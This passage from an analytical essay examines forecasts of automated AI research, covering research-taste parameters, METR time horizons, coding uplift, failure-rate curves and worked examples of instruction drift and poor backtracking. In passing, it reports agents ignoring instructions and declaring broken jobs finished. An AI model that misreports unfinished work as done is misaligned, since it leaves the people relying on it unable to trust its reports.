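So the forecast depends heavily on $m$, but there is little evidence for its value. When the AI Futures Project built the model, it had no direct trend in AI's research taste to extrapolate, so it estimated how quickly taste would improve from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on a variety of other metrics. This is a reasonable start, but it treats taste as a typical skill, whereas the agents' engineering has clearly been improving faster than their judgement.

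The human side of the scale is not much better supported. A survey with twelve respondents supports the assumption that each step up the human range multiplies taste by about the same factor, but there is no data to test this beyond that range. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who summarized the model, noted that it implies an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have ideas about 50 times better. He had no idea whether that was right.

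Kwa also questioned the averaging. The best researchers at a company set directions for everyone else, so they probably contribute disproportionately to its taste. One of the developers agreed that a plain average wasn't the best choice and said they had run out of time to change it. Another reader argued that taste comes from experience with experiments and goes out of date as research moves into new territory. If so, AI can't learn it once from textbooks and keep it.

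*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) has since measured part of taste directly. The benchmark has eight unpublished tasks modelled on research at leading AI companies. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent implements them, so a model can't score well just by being a better programmer. A run ends after 40 hours of processor time on an H100, a common AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best attempt on each task as the baseline. A model that matches the baseline score with half the compute gets a multiplier of 2.

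Of the 20 models, Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

These trends allow a rough estimate of $m$, given a growth rate for effective compute. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that software efficiency is growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold, or 3.7 doublings, a year. The trend up to December 2025 gives an $m$ of about 0.23, close to Lifland's 0.248, while the trend since then gives about 1.1, more than three times $\beta$.

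That would settle the matter if the recent trend were reliable, but the trend depends on how Sherburn scores the runs. Measured by the final score a model reaches, the trend doesn't break, and performance doubles every 14.6 months. The two measures probably differ because scores rise slowly late in a run, so a model that ends only slightly higher can pass the expert's score much earlier. The units also don't quite match, because the multiplier applies to experiment compute, whereas $T$ multiplies all of throughput. In the AI Futures Model, doubling experiment compute raises throughput by at most 57%. With that adjustment, the recent trend gives an $m$ of about 0.7, still well above $\beta$.

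A larger gap is that TasteVal gives the model its research problem. The agents in the shadow evaluations were also given a question, but they had to decide what would count as an answer, and the graders found them weakest at this. Two other benchmarks test judgement about what to pursue. Anthropic's TASTE compares models' judgements of research proposals with those of experienced AI safety researchers, using cases where the researchers agree. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. A good proposal that nobody else thought of would also score badly on this test. Neither benchmark measures progress per experiment, so neither gives a value for $T$.

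Evidence of this kind has already led to changes in the model's parameter values. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project cited a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, in which Opus 5 appeared to match human experts' taste on verifiable tasks. Lifland responded by raising the slope of AI taste from 2.1 to 2.3, and the advantage of the top researcher over the median one from 3.7 to 4. Because $m$ is proportional to the slope times the logarithm of that advantage, these changes raise $m$ from 0.248 to about 0.29, with everything else unchanged. Brendan Halstead, another developer, uses 2.69 and 4.35, which give about 0.36. Daniel Kokotajlo's values of 3 and roughly 4 give about 0.38.

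The three people built the same model and read the same evidence, but with $\beta$ held at 0.315, Lifland's central estimate does not meet the condition for a taste-only singularity, while the other two central estimates do. This comparison is approximate because their values of $\beta$ may differ too.

Other models don't take research taste as an input but involve a similar uncertainty. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden use a parameter $r$, the returns to software research. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling of capability comes faster than the last. They estimate $r$ from how quickly software has improved as the labour going into AI research has grown, then adjust it for compute bottlenecks and for AI becoming smarter. Their median is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance of acceleration at about 60%.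 The analysis starts after AI has automated AI research, so the failures of current agents can delay the start but aren't reflected in $r$.

### From time horizons to coding uplift

Taste matters most after AC. To estimate when AC would arrive, the developers originally extrapolated METR's time horizons to a length that seemed long enough for an AI to replace a company's programmers. They converted this length into a level of effective compute, and the model calculated when AI would reach that level.

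But nobody knew how long a horizon was long enough. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), Kokotajlo cut the required horizon at 80% reliability from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had been so impressive. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the median date for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) switched in August to coding uplift as their preferred anchor. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They kept time horizons and added company revenue as alternative anchors with less weight. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one makes sense because an uplift of 1 means that AI isn't helping.

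Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The doubling time applies to the uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028.

In the full model, the developers use the same two observations, today's uplift and its doubling time, to calibrate how the share of automated coding tasks rises with effective compute. They can read the capability level for AC off the calibrated curve, so they no longer have to choose it. After adjusting for factors the model omits, Kokotajlo gave a median date for AC of November 2027, Halstead gave January 2029 and Lifland gave January 2030.

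This is an improvement, because an uplift of 20 is much easier to interpret than a time horizon of a year. The measurements are still poor. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 lies between the 1.04 to 1.2 found in a METR study, which METR thinks is too low, and the 4 from the Anthropic staff survey. The doubling time relies on an Anthropic survey from seven months earlier, which gave 1.25. If the staff overestimated by the same factor both times, the true uplift would be lower but the growth would still look fast.

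Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for AC. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the parameters for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, but acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

The new anchor also changes how a forecaster should treat the agents' failures. If engineers lose time because an agent ignores instructions or declares a broken job finished, their uplift is already lower, so subtracting more for instruction drift would count it twice. Halstead similarly argues that problems with "epistemics and alignment", which might hold back AC, should already show up in the uplift trend, but could slow it later if they improve more slowly than technical skill. In that case, a forecaster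 would lengthen the future doubling time and leave today's uplift unchanged.

The August revision also changed the equations to simulate training runs explicitly, because a better training method does nothing for an AI until somebody trains a model with it. This change makes very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts for SAR to 2027 after METR measured an acceleration at Anthropic that the model had not predicted.

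### A model without taste

Kwa built the simpler METR model in February 2026, partly because the AI Futures Model was so sensitive to assumptions about time horizons. It has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. Its two equations are

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\left(\frac{H}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}S^{1-\beta},\qquad f=\frac{1}{1+\left(E_{1/2}/CS\right)^{v}}.$$

As before, $S$ is software efficiency and $\beta$ sets how fast improvements get harder. $H$ is human labour and $C$ is compute, and Kwa specifies both in advance. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ are the returns to labour and compute. $f$ is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do, and $E_{1/2}$ is the effective compute at which $f$ reaches one half. $v$ sets how quickly better AI turns into more automation.

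People work only on the tasks AI can't do. When AI handles half the tasks, people can put twice as much labour into each remaining task, and when it handles 99%, they can put in a hundred times as much. Kwa assumes that the automated tasks never delay the rest of the work, and that people can't make up for too little work on one task by doing more of another.

The forecast depends mostly on how much $f$ has to rise. Kwa takes $1/v$ to be between 1.5 and 4.2. At the midpoint, effective compute has to grow about 490,000-fold for AI to go from automating half of all tasks to automating 99% of them, which takes about five years at 13-fold growth a year. Kwa puts $f$ at 25% to 50% at the start of 2026, which would put 99% automation in the early 2030s. The full simulations, which allow for faster research as automation spreads and slower growth in compute and staff after 2029, give a median date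 of 2032. Lower values of $v$ and higher values of $\beta$ delay that date most.

METR presents this as a model of timelines to AC or SAR, not of the takeoff after SAR, and the equations show why. When $f$ is close to 1, available labour grows roughly in proportion to $S^v$, so software alone could accelerate progress only if $v\alpha$ exceeded $\beta$. Kwa's ranges put $v\alpha$ at about 0.23 at most and $\beta$ at 0.3 or more, so the model can't produce self-sustaining acceleration, however much AI's judgement improves. If superhuman taste makes research far more efficient, takeoff could be much faster than the model suggests.

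Leaving taste out also affects the years before SAR. Kwa regards early research taste as continuous with the planning involved in coding, so a single measure of automation can cover both. The shadow evaluations count against this view, because the agents planned and debugged their experiments well but then drew the wrong conclusions about what to do next. A forecaster could respond by lowering $v$, so that the last tasks take longer to automate. But $f$ always approaches 100% as effective compute grows, so the model cannot represent a failure that scaling never fixes.

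The table lists where each failure could enter the models.

| Model | Main inputs | Poor backtracking | Instruction drift | Weak research taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's framework (2023) | Training compute needed for AGI; gap between 20% and 100% of tasks; spending on compute and research | Widens the gap if it delays the last tasks more than the first | Drops out if organisations could fix it within a year; otherwise as for backtracking | No separate input; can only delay the automation of research tasks |
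| AI Futures Project's model (2025, revised 2026) | Compute for training and experiments; human labour; coding uplift and its doubling time; level and slope of AI taste; $\beta$ | Lowers taste $T$; lowers $m$ only if the loss grows with scale | Lowers coding uplift, where measurements may already include it | Lowers $T$, and lowers $m$ if taste improves slowly |
| Forethought's model | Initial speed-up from full automation; returns to software research $r$; distance to the limits of software | Delays the starting point only | Delays the starting point only | Delays the starting point only |
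| METR's simpler model (2026) | Human labour; compute; current share of tasks automated $f$; speed of automation $v$; returns to labour and compute; $\beta$ | Lowers $f$ or $v$ | Lowers $f$, where estimates from uplift may already include it | No separate input; can only lower $f$ or $v$ |

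## Four ways a failure can enter the model

The same failure can modestly delay takeoff in a model or prevent it entirely, depending on which variable the forecaster changes. Instruction drift is easiest to express as a failure rate per hour of work, and poor backtracking as wasted compute. Weak research taste can enter as a lower level of taste or as slower growth in taste. The round numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

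### Drift as a failure rate per hour

Suppose an agent has the same small chance of ruining a task in every hour of it. If its 50% time horizon is $h$ hours, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$P(t)=2^{-t/h}.$$

Both lengths are in human working time. With a 16-hour horizon, an agent has a 50% chance of getting through each 16-hour stretch without a fatal error. An 80-hour project has five such stretches, so the agent completes it $2^{-5}$, or about 3%, of the time. If drift causes half of the fatal errors and a better scaffold eliminates it, the failure rate halves and the horizon doubles to 32 hours. The agent then completes 18% of such projects, almost six times as many.

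*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed this formula because a constant failure rate fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one free parameter instead of two. A long task might be a chain of subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole task. With a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and an agent that has worked for ten hours without failing is as likely to fail in the eleventh hour as it was in the first.

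Instruction drift fits that picture only loosely. If the scaffold's summaries drop the instructions, the risk jumps each time the scaffold writes a summary instead of staying the same every hour. Most breaches also aren't fatal. Both papers in the shadow evaluations were over the page limit, but a person could have fixed that in an hour. The formula should use the rate of errors that nobody corrects in time, which could be much lower than the rate at which an agent breaks its instructions.

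The sixfold gain also translates into a smaller speedup in a takeoff forecast. In the AI Futures Project's model, having six times as much coding labour is equivalent to having the original labour work about 2.4 times as fast, and experiments still have to wait for compute.

### Testing the constant rate

If the failure rate is constant, the 80% time horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5\approx0.32$ times the 50% horizon, or about a third of it. In METR's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote the paper, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio was about a quarter, which was close enough to the prediction given the noise.

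Newer models fit worse. Wikipedia's article *METR* lists METR's measurements for Claude Opus 4.6 as an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes and a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, a ratio of about a tenth. For GPT-5.2 the ratio is about a seventh. The 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours according to Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But even at 5.3 hours, the ratio would be only 0.22 if the 80% horizon stayed the same.

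Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had reanalysed METR's data by fitting a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter $k$ lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. At $k=1$ the rate is constant, and below 1 it falls. For every AI model $k$ was below 1, mostly around 0.6, and for humans it was about 0.37. Better models had lower failure rates throughout a task, but $k$ hardly changed from one generation to the next.

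The value of fixing drift depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The table keeps the 16-hour horizon from the example and gives the two more flexible curves the ratio observed for Opus 4.6. METR uses the log-logistic curve.

| Curve | Success on an 80-hour project | Success after halving the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 3% | 18% |
| Weibull | 22% | 34% |
| Log-logistic | 28% | 37% |

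If one of the other curves is right, a forecast that assumes a constant rate is therefore too pessimistic about long projects today and greatly overstates the gain from eliminating drift. That gain is a factor of about 1.3 on METR's curve, compared with almost six under a constant rate.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the flatter curves can't show whether agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Each of METR's tasks has only one length, so the long tasks are different tasks from the short ones. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 4 hours on half of all tasks and 64 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each task. Across all tasks, its 80% horizon is about 2.7 hours and its 50% horizon about 12 hours, a ratio of 0.22. The average curve flattens because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.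 Zhao shows that any log-logistic curve with a ratio of a quarter or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

METR's repeated runs suggest that tasks do differ a lot in how often an agent succeeds on them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If the agent had an even chance of success on every run, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

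*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closer to holding the kind of task fixed. It used generated tasks of adjustable length and collected 10,664 runs. A constant failure rate per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to some length, and then their success rate dropped sharply. This is only limited support for Ord's original idea, because the comparison included only a constant rate, a sudden drop and a straight line, and so could not have detected a falling rate. More usefully, the steepness of the decline depended on the type of task almost as much as on the model, which is the variation a mixture requires.

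The failure rate may also depend on the length of the task. Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous answer. The model got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. An agent on a six-day project has far more in its context than an agent on a one-hour task, so its failure rate could already be higher in the first hour. But these were arithmetic exercises on two small models, and the size of the effect for research agents is unknown.

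In a forecast, it is safer to treat METR's curve as an average over a mixed set of tasks than as a description of what happens within a single task. Even as an average, the curve has to be extrapolated far beyond the data to reach 80 hours. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and its enlarged suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the typical spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a constant failure rate, that error alone would put the chance of success on the 80-hour project anywhere from 0.03% to 22%.

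Checking the work partway through matters more than any of these refinements. Suppose the 80-hour project splits into five 16-hour pieces, and each piece can be reliably checked when it is finished. Each piece needs two attempts on average, so the agent does about 160 hours of work. Without these checks, it needs 32 attempts at the whole project on average, which is 2,560 hours if every attempt runs to the end. Zhao's experiment illustrates the benefit. When the model received the correct answer to step 24 and did the last 24 steps as a new task, its error rate returned to about what it was on short tasks. However, this required somebody to know the correct answer to that step.

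### Poor backtracking as wasted compute

A research project can fail without any single error when the agent spends its budget on an idea that was never going to work. Suppose three in four research directions are dead ends, a good direction needs 40% of the budget to produce a result, and a skilled researcher recognises a dead end after spending 10%.

The researcher can abandon six dead ends and still have 40% left for a seventh direction. The chance that at least one of the seven is good is $1-0.75^7$, or 87%. An agent that never abandons a direction gets only one try and succeeds 25% of the time.

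A company could also reach 87% by running seven such agents on different directions. A quarter of them would stop at 40% of their budget and the rest would use all of it, for a total of about six budgets. The researcher would use about 0.6 of a budget on average, because many searches end early.

For a takeoff model, the average budget spent per success is more useful. Each good direction comes with three dead ends on average, so the researcher spends $0.4+3\times0.1=0.7$ of a budget per success, and the agents spend $0.4+3\times1=3.4$. Poor backtracking therefore makes each success use 4.9 times as much budget. If the budget is mainly experiment compute, progress per experiment falls by a factor of 4.9, which the AI Futures Project's model would represent as lower taste. If the budget is mainly model usage, as it was in the shadow evaluations, a company may be able to compensate by spending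 more money. The personas agent spent $1,130 on model usage and $392 on processors, and the TabPFN agent spent $1,235 and $69.

Six budgets can make up for the missing skill only if the company has a way to identify a good result. On a verifiable task, it can use the score. On an open-ended task, a company that picks one of seven finished papers at random is back to a 25% chance of getting a good one. If an AI reviewer passed every good project and a fifth of the bad ones, choosing at random among those that passed would give a good one 61% of the time.

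Kirgis and colleagues hope that AI reviewers can do this job, because the agents' own reviewers kept rejecting papers that deserved rejection. But they can't tell whether those reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected anything. The Stanford tool accepted all four drafts it received. Neither ever switched between accept and reject, so there is no evidence yet that either could identify the best paper.

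The seven agents also have to try different directions. Copies of one model with the same prompt will tend to start with the same idea, and if all seven choose the same direction, the chance of success is still 25%. GPT-5, for example, would have left about a third of METR's tasks unsolved even with unlimited retries. Assuming a constant failure rate would predict much better results from retrying, because it treats each attempt as independent. A scaffold can reduce the overlap by assigning each agent a different direction, but only directions the model can generate.

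The real agents also gave up good ideas too soon, an error the example leaves out. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents tended to end up with their weakest hypothesis because they began with their most ambitious one. Suppose the searcher in the example drops dead ends after 10% of the budget but also drops half of the good directions by mistake. Its chance of success falls from 87% to 61%. If it drops nine in ten good directions, the chance is 16%, lower than for the agent that never gives up. A scaffold that only instructs agents to abandon ideas faster could therefore make them perform worse.

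A forecaster can't tell from the shadow evaluations which of these errors does more harm. The TabPFN agent made both and still finished with 59% of its model budget unspent. Using the example's numbers, that would have paid for another dead end and a complete good direction. GPT-5.6 Sol made a different error on the same project, spending most of its money trying out hypotheses before scaling one up.

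### Weak taste as a lower level

Suppose an AI's taste is half of what a forecaster assumed at every level of effective compute, while experiment throughput stays constant. In the AI Futures Project's model, every improvement in software efficiency then takes twice as long, so progress that would have taken two years takes four. If progress was accelerating, it still accelerates, but more slowly.

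The delay is shorter if the company keeps buying processors. Suppose throughput doubles every year, and call the first year's research one unit. The second year adds two more, so a two-year programme requires three units. With half the taste, the company needs six units to get equally far, which takes 2.8 years. The delay is ten months, compared with two years at constant throughput. However long the programme, halving taste delays it by at most one doubling time of throughput, which is one year here. The 4.9-fold loss from poor backtracking would delay it by at most 2.3 doubling times.

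This limit means that if two forecasters disagree by a factor of four about how bad the agents' judgement is, their dates will differ by at most two doubling times of throughput. The limit doesn't apply when throughput stops growing, for example because the company can't get more processors.

### Weak taste as slower growth

Slower growth in taste lowers $m$. Progress from software alone accelerates only if $m$ exceeds $\beta$, which sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

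Suppose $\beta=1$ and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year. If $m$ is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so any number of doublings takes no more than 7.7 years in total, though physical limits would end the process sooner. If $m$ is 0.9, each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before. The table compares lowering $m$ to 0.9 with halving the level of taste and leaving $m$ at 1.2.

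| Doublings of software efficiency | Original forecast ($m=1.2$) | Half the taste ($m=1.2$) | Slower growth in taste ($m=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year |
| 10 | 5.8 years | 11.6 years | 13.9 years |
| 20 | 7.2 years | 14.5 years | 41.8 years |
| 30 | 7.6 years | 15.2 years | 97.5 years |

Halving the level only delays takeoff, while lowering $m$ by a quarter determines whether software alone produces a runaway takeoff. Early on, though, halving the level looks worse, because it doubles the time to the first improvement and lowering $m$ doesn't change that time. After ten doublings, the two forecasts are still only about two years apart. Anyone who judges the failures by how much they slow research today is mostly measuring the level, which matters less for takeoff.

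The value $\beta=1$ was chosen only for convenience, and the AI Futures Project uses a much lower one. The outcome is still sensitive to $m$ with the project's numbers, since cutting Halstead's or Kokotajlo's central value of $m$ by a quarter would move that value from above Lifland's central $\beta$ to below it. Even in the slow case, AI keeps improving if training compute keeps growing, but the supply of chips sets the pace.

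The dead-end example shows how a loss of level becomes slower growth when a failure gets worse as AI improves. If half of all directions are dead ends, an agent that never backtracks needs 2.8 times as much effort per result as the researcher. If nine in ten are, it needs 7.2 times as much. Suppose that software efficiency doubles ten times and that the share of dead ends rises from a half to nine tenths as the easy ideas run out. The agent's disadvantage then grows 2.6-fold, which is 1.4 doublings spread over ten, so $m$ falls by about 0.14. That would take Lifland's August value from 0.29 to 0.15.

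The disadvantage could also shrink. Suppose the share of dead ends stays at three in four, but over the same ten doublings agents learn to abandon them as quickly as the researcher does. The 4.9-fold disadvantage disappears, which adds about 0.23 to $m$. A severe failure that fades in this way delays the start of takeoff but makes it faster once it begins.

### Counting the same failure twice

If a forecaster combines all four translations, most of the resulting reduction is probably spurious. For the TabPFN run, the forecaster might multiply an 18% chance of surviving drift by 0.29 for poor backtracking (25% divided by 87%) and by a half for weak taste, which gives less than 3%.

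METR's time horizons already reflect every cause of failure on METR's tasks. An agent that stuck with a bad approach until its budget ran out counts as a failure in those data, just like one that forgot its task. If $h$ comes from METR, multiplying by a separate penalty for backtracking counts the same failed runs twice. The extra penalty makes sense only for dead ends that METR's well-specified tasks don't contain, and nobody has measured what share of all dead ends those are.

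Multiplying also assumes that the failures occur independently. If drift and poor backtracking each ruin half of all projects independently, a quarter of the projects survive. If they ruin the same half, perhaps because both happen on the hardest projects, half survive. The runs that Fei and colleagues catalogued typically showed many failure patterns at once, so overlap is probably common.

Fixing one cause at a time can also mislead. Both NeurIPS papers were bad and broke the page limit. Fixing the drift alone, with a reminder about the limit, would have got them to the reviewers, who would have rejected them anyway. Fixing the research alone wouldn't have helped either, because the conference would have rejected a good paper that was too long. The effects of separate fixes therefore may not add up to the effect of fixing both, so a forecaster needs at least some runs with both fixes.

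Another possible overlap is between $\beta$ and $m$. As the share of dead ends rises from a half to nine tenths, the number of budgets the skilled researcher uses per success also rises, from 0.5 to 1.3. That increase is part of what people mean when they say ideas are getting harder to find, so it belongs in $\beta$. Only the agent's additional increase belongs in $m$, because putting its whole increase there would count the researcher's part twice.

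### When people supply the missing skill

Kirgis and colleagues designed their test to match a way of working in which researchers hand over a whole project and judge the result. Companies don't have to work this way. In the dead-end example, the agent's chance of success rises from 25% to the researcher's 87% if a person checks in each time it has spent 10% of its budget on a new direction and tells it whether to continue.

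This takes about 3.5 decisions per project on average. If each decision takes two hours, one person working a 40-hour week could supervise five or six projects. The failure would then cause few projects to fail, but it would limit how many each person can run. The company's labour uplift could still be large.

The two-hour figure may be optimistic. Nguyen found the TabPFN paper "impossible to quickly distill", even after it had been rewritten for readability. If checking a direction takes two days, a supervisor can't keep up with even one project a week.

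Human supervision can compensate for an AI's poor judgement only until the SAR milestone, when the AI has to supply the judgement itself. Poor backtracking could therefore delay SAR by years, even if it barely affects the progress speed-up in the years before. A forecaster who estimates the effect of this failure from a supervised company's current productivity would miss that delay.

### What the logs would have to record

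Existing logs were good enough to identify the failures. Estimating parameters would take some changes to the experiments as well as to the logs.

Zhao recommends estimating a failure rate by recording whether each run is still correct at checkpoints fixed in advance. Tasks of different lengths should share the same opening steps, since results at the end of a task can't show whether those steps are harder when the task is longer. To isolate drift, the log would also have to record whether each broken instruction was still in the text the model was reading at the time, and whether anyone corrected the breach before it did damage.

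For backtracking, the log should list each direction the agent tried, with the money and processor time it had used when it moved on. Kirgis and colleagues already tracked total spending over time. The log can't be used to tell whether the rejected approaches would have worked, so somebody has to pursue a sample of them properly. The reviewers need a similar test, on good papers as well as bad ones. An obvious candidate is the human researchers' own paper on personas, which is now public.

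Measuring the level of taste requires people and agents to work on the same problems with the same experiment compute, as in TasteVal. The ratio of their progress per experiment is then in the units the model uses. Some of the problems should require the agent to decide what would count as an answer.

Growth in taste is the hardest to estimate because it is a slope, and small errors in the measured levels become large errors in the slope. TasteVal's confidence interval for Opus 5.5 spans roughly a factor of two either way. Suppose a forecaster has two such measurements from models released a year apart, with 3.7 doublings of effective compute between them. The estimate of $m$ would have a margin of error of about 0.37 in each direction, which is larger than $\beta$. Testing several more generations of models on the same tasks would narrow that margin. Forecasters would also have to add harder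 tasks as the models improve, since a failure that grows with difficulty stays hidden on a fixed set of problems.

All of this depends on how someone defines a dead end or a breach. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they may have more readily noticed failures that fitted their expectations. Writing the definitions down before the run, as Zhao did for the arithmetic experiments, would at least stop people from adjusting them to fit the result.

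## Extrapolating task horizons

The simplest forecast of automated research extends the trend in time horizons until AI can complete tasks as long as research projects. Time-horizon data go back to 2019, whereas nobody has tracked agents' failure rates or research taste for long enough to extend a trend with confidence.

### From human timings to a horizon

To measure task horizons, METR first times people on a set of tasks. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, used 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast takes eight hours. The researchers recorded more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals,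 totalling 2,529 hours.

The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person took two hours and another took eight, the task counts as four hours. The curve that METR fits to each agent's results is logistic:

$$\ln\frac{P(t)}{1-P(t)}=a-s\log_2 t$$

Here $P(t)$ is the agent's chance of completing a task of length $t$, $a$ reflects its ability, and $s$ is how steeply its chances fall as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is $2^{a/s}$. At 80% the left side is $\ln 4$, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of $2^{1.386/s}$. If $s$ is 0.6, that factor is 5, about what Kwa and colleagues found.

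The pattern in GPT-5's repeated runs holds more widely. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. The share would be about 60% if the curve, which gives an average over tasks, also gave the true odds for each one.

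METR measures task length by timing people who get the same instructions as the agents and no background in the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who knows the code might need much less time.

### The trend up to November 2026

The table shows how much task horizons have changed. The Opus 4.6 figures come from Cotra, and the rest from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January.

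| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper bound ÷ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

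Task horizons have recently grown faster than their long-run rate of doubling every seven months. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days). This is roughly twice as fast as the long-run trend but a little slower than the January estimate for models since 2024. The update therefore confirms the faster pace but doesn't show further acceleration.

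To predict a date for automated research from this trend, a forecaster has to assume that the growth is real and will continue, that some horizon is long enough for AI to take over research, and that the measured tasks are representative of research. People have objected to all of these assumptions.

### Is the growth real?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with length. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. Their curves also predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's did on all 12 scores they used.

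This matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as the early versions of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincide. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates followed METR's plotted horizons almost exactly. So their criticism affects how to interpret a jump in the horizon in 2023 more than it affects the trend. They say they don't challenge the exponential growth.

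Lewis (2026) makes the more general objection, in *General capability*, that calling AI improvement exponential requires a scale on which each extra unit always represents the same amount of improvement, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. In METR's equation, for example, if a model's ability $a$ rises by the same amount every month, its horizon grows exponentially, so the same progress looks steady on one scale and explosive on the other. This is a good reason not to infer an explosion in capability from the graph. It is a weaker objection to a forecast that only needs the date when the horizon reaches a certain length.

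The shortage of long tasks is a more practical worry. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite and used estimated times for the rest. It also needs tasks that a model fails in order to put an upper limit on the model's ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that, as a result, nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

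The November update partly addresses this, since METR added longer tasks and still found fast growth. But most of the human completion times in the new suite are also estimates. If the estimates are too high by the same factor at every length, all the horizons are too long, but the doubling time is still right. If people overestimate mainly the longest tasks, the measured trend is too steep. For instance, if the week-long tasks would really take half a week, one of the recent doublings is only an estimation error.

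Other checks suggest that the doubling time is more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. One untested bias is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and the true growth faster than measured.

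The choice of tasks has a larger effect. When METR enlarged its suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the two suites overlapped heavily. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore depends on the collection of tasks, and another reasonable collection could shift it by a fifth or more. A shift of that size would still leave growth far faster than the seven-month trend.

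### Will it continue?

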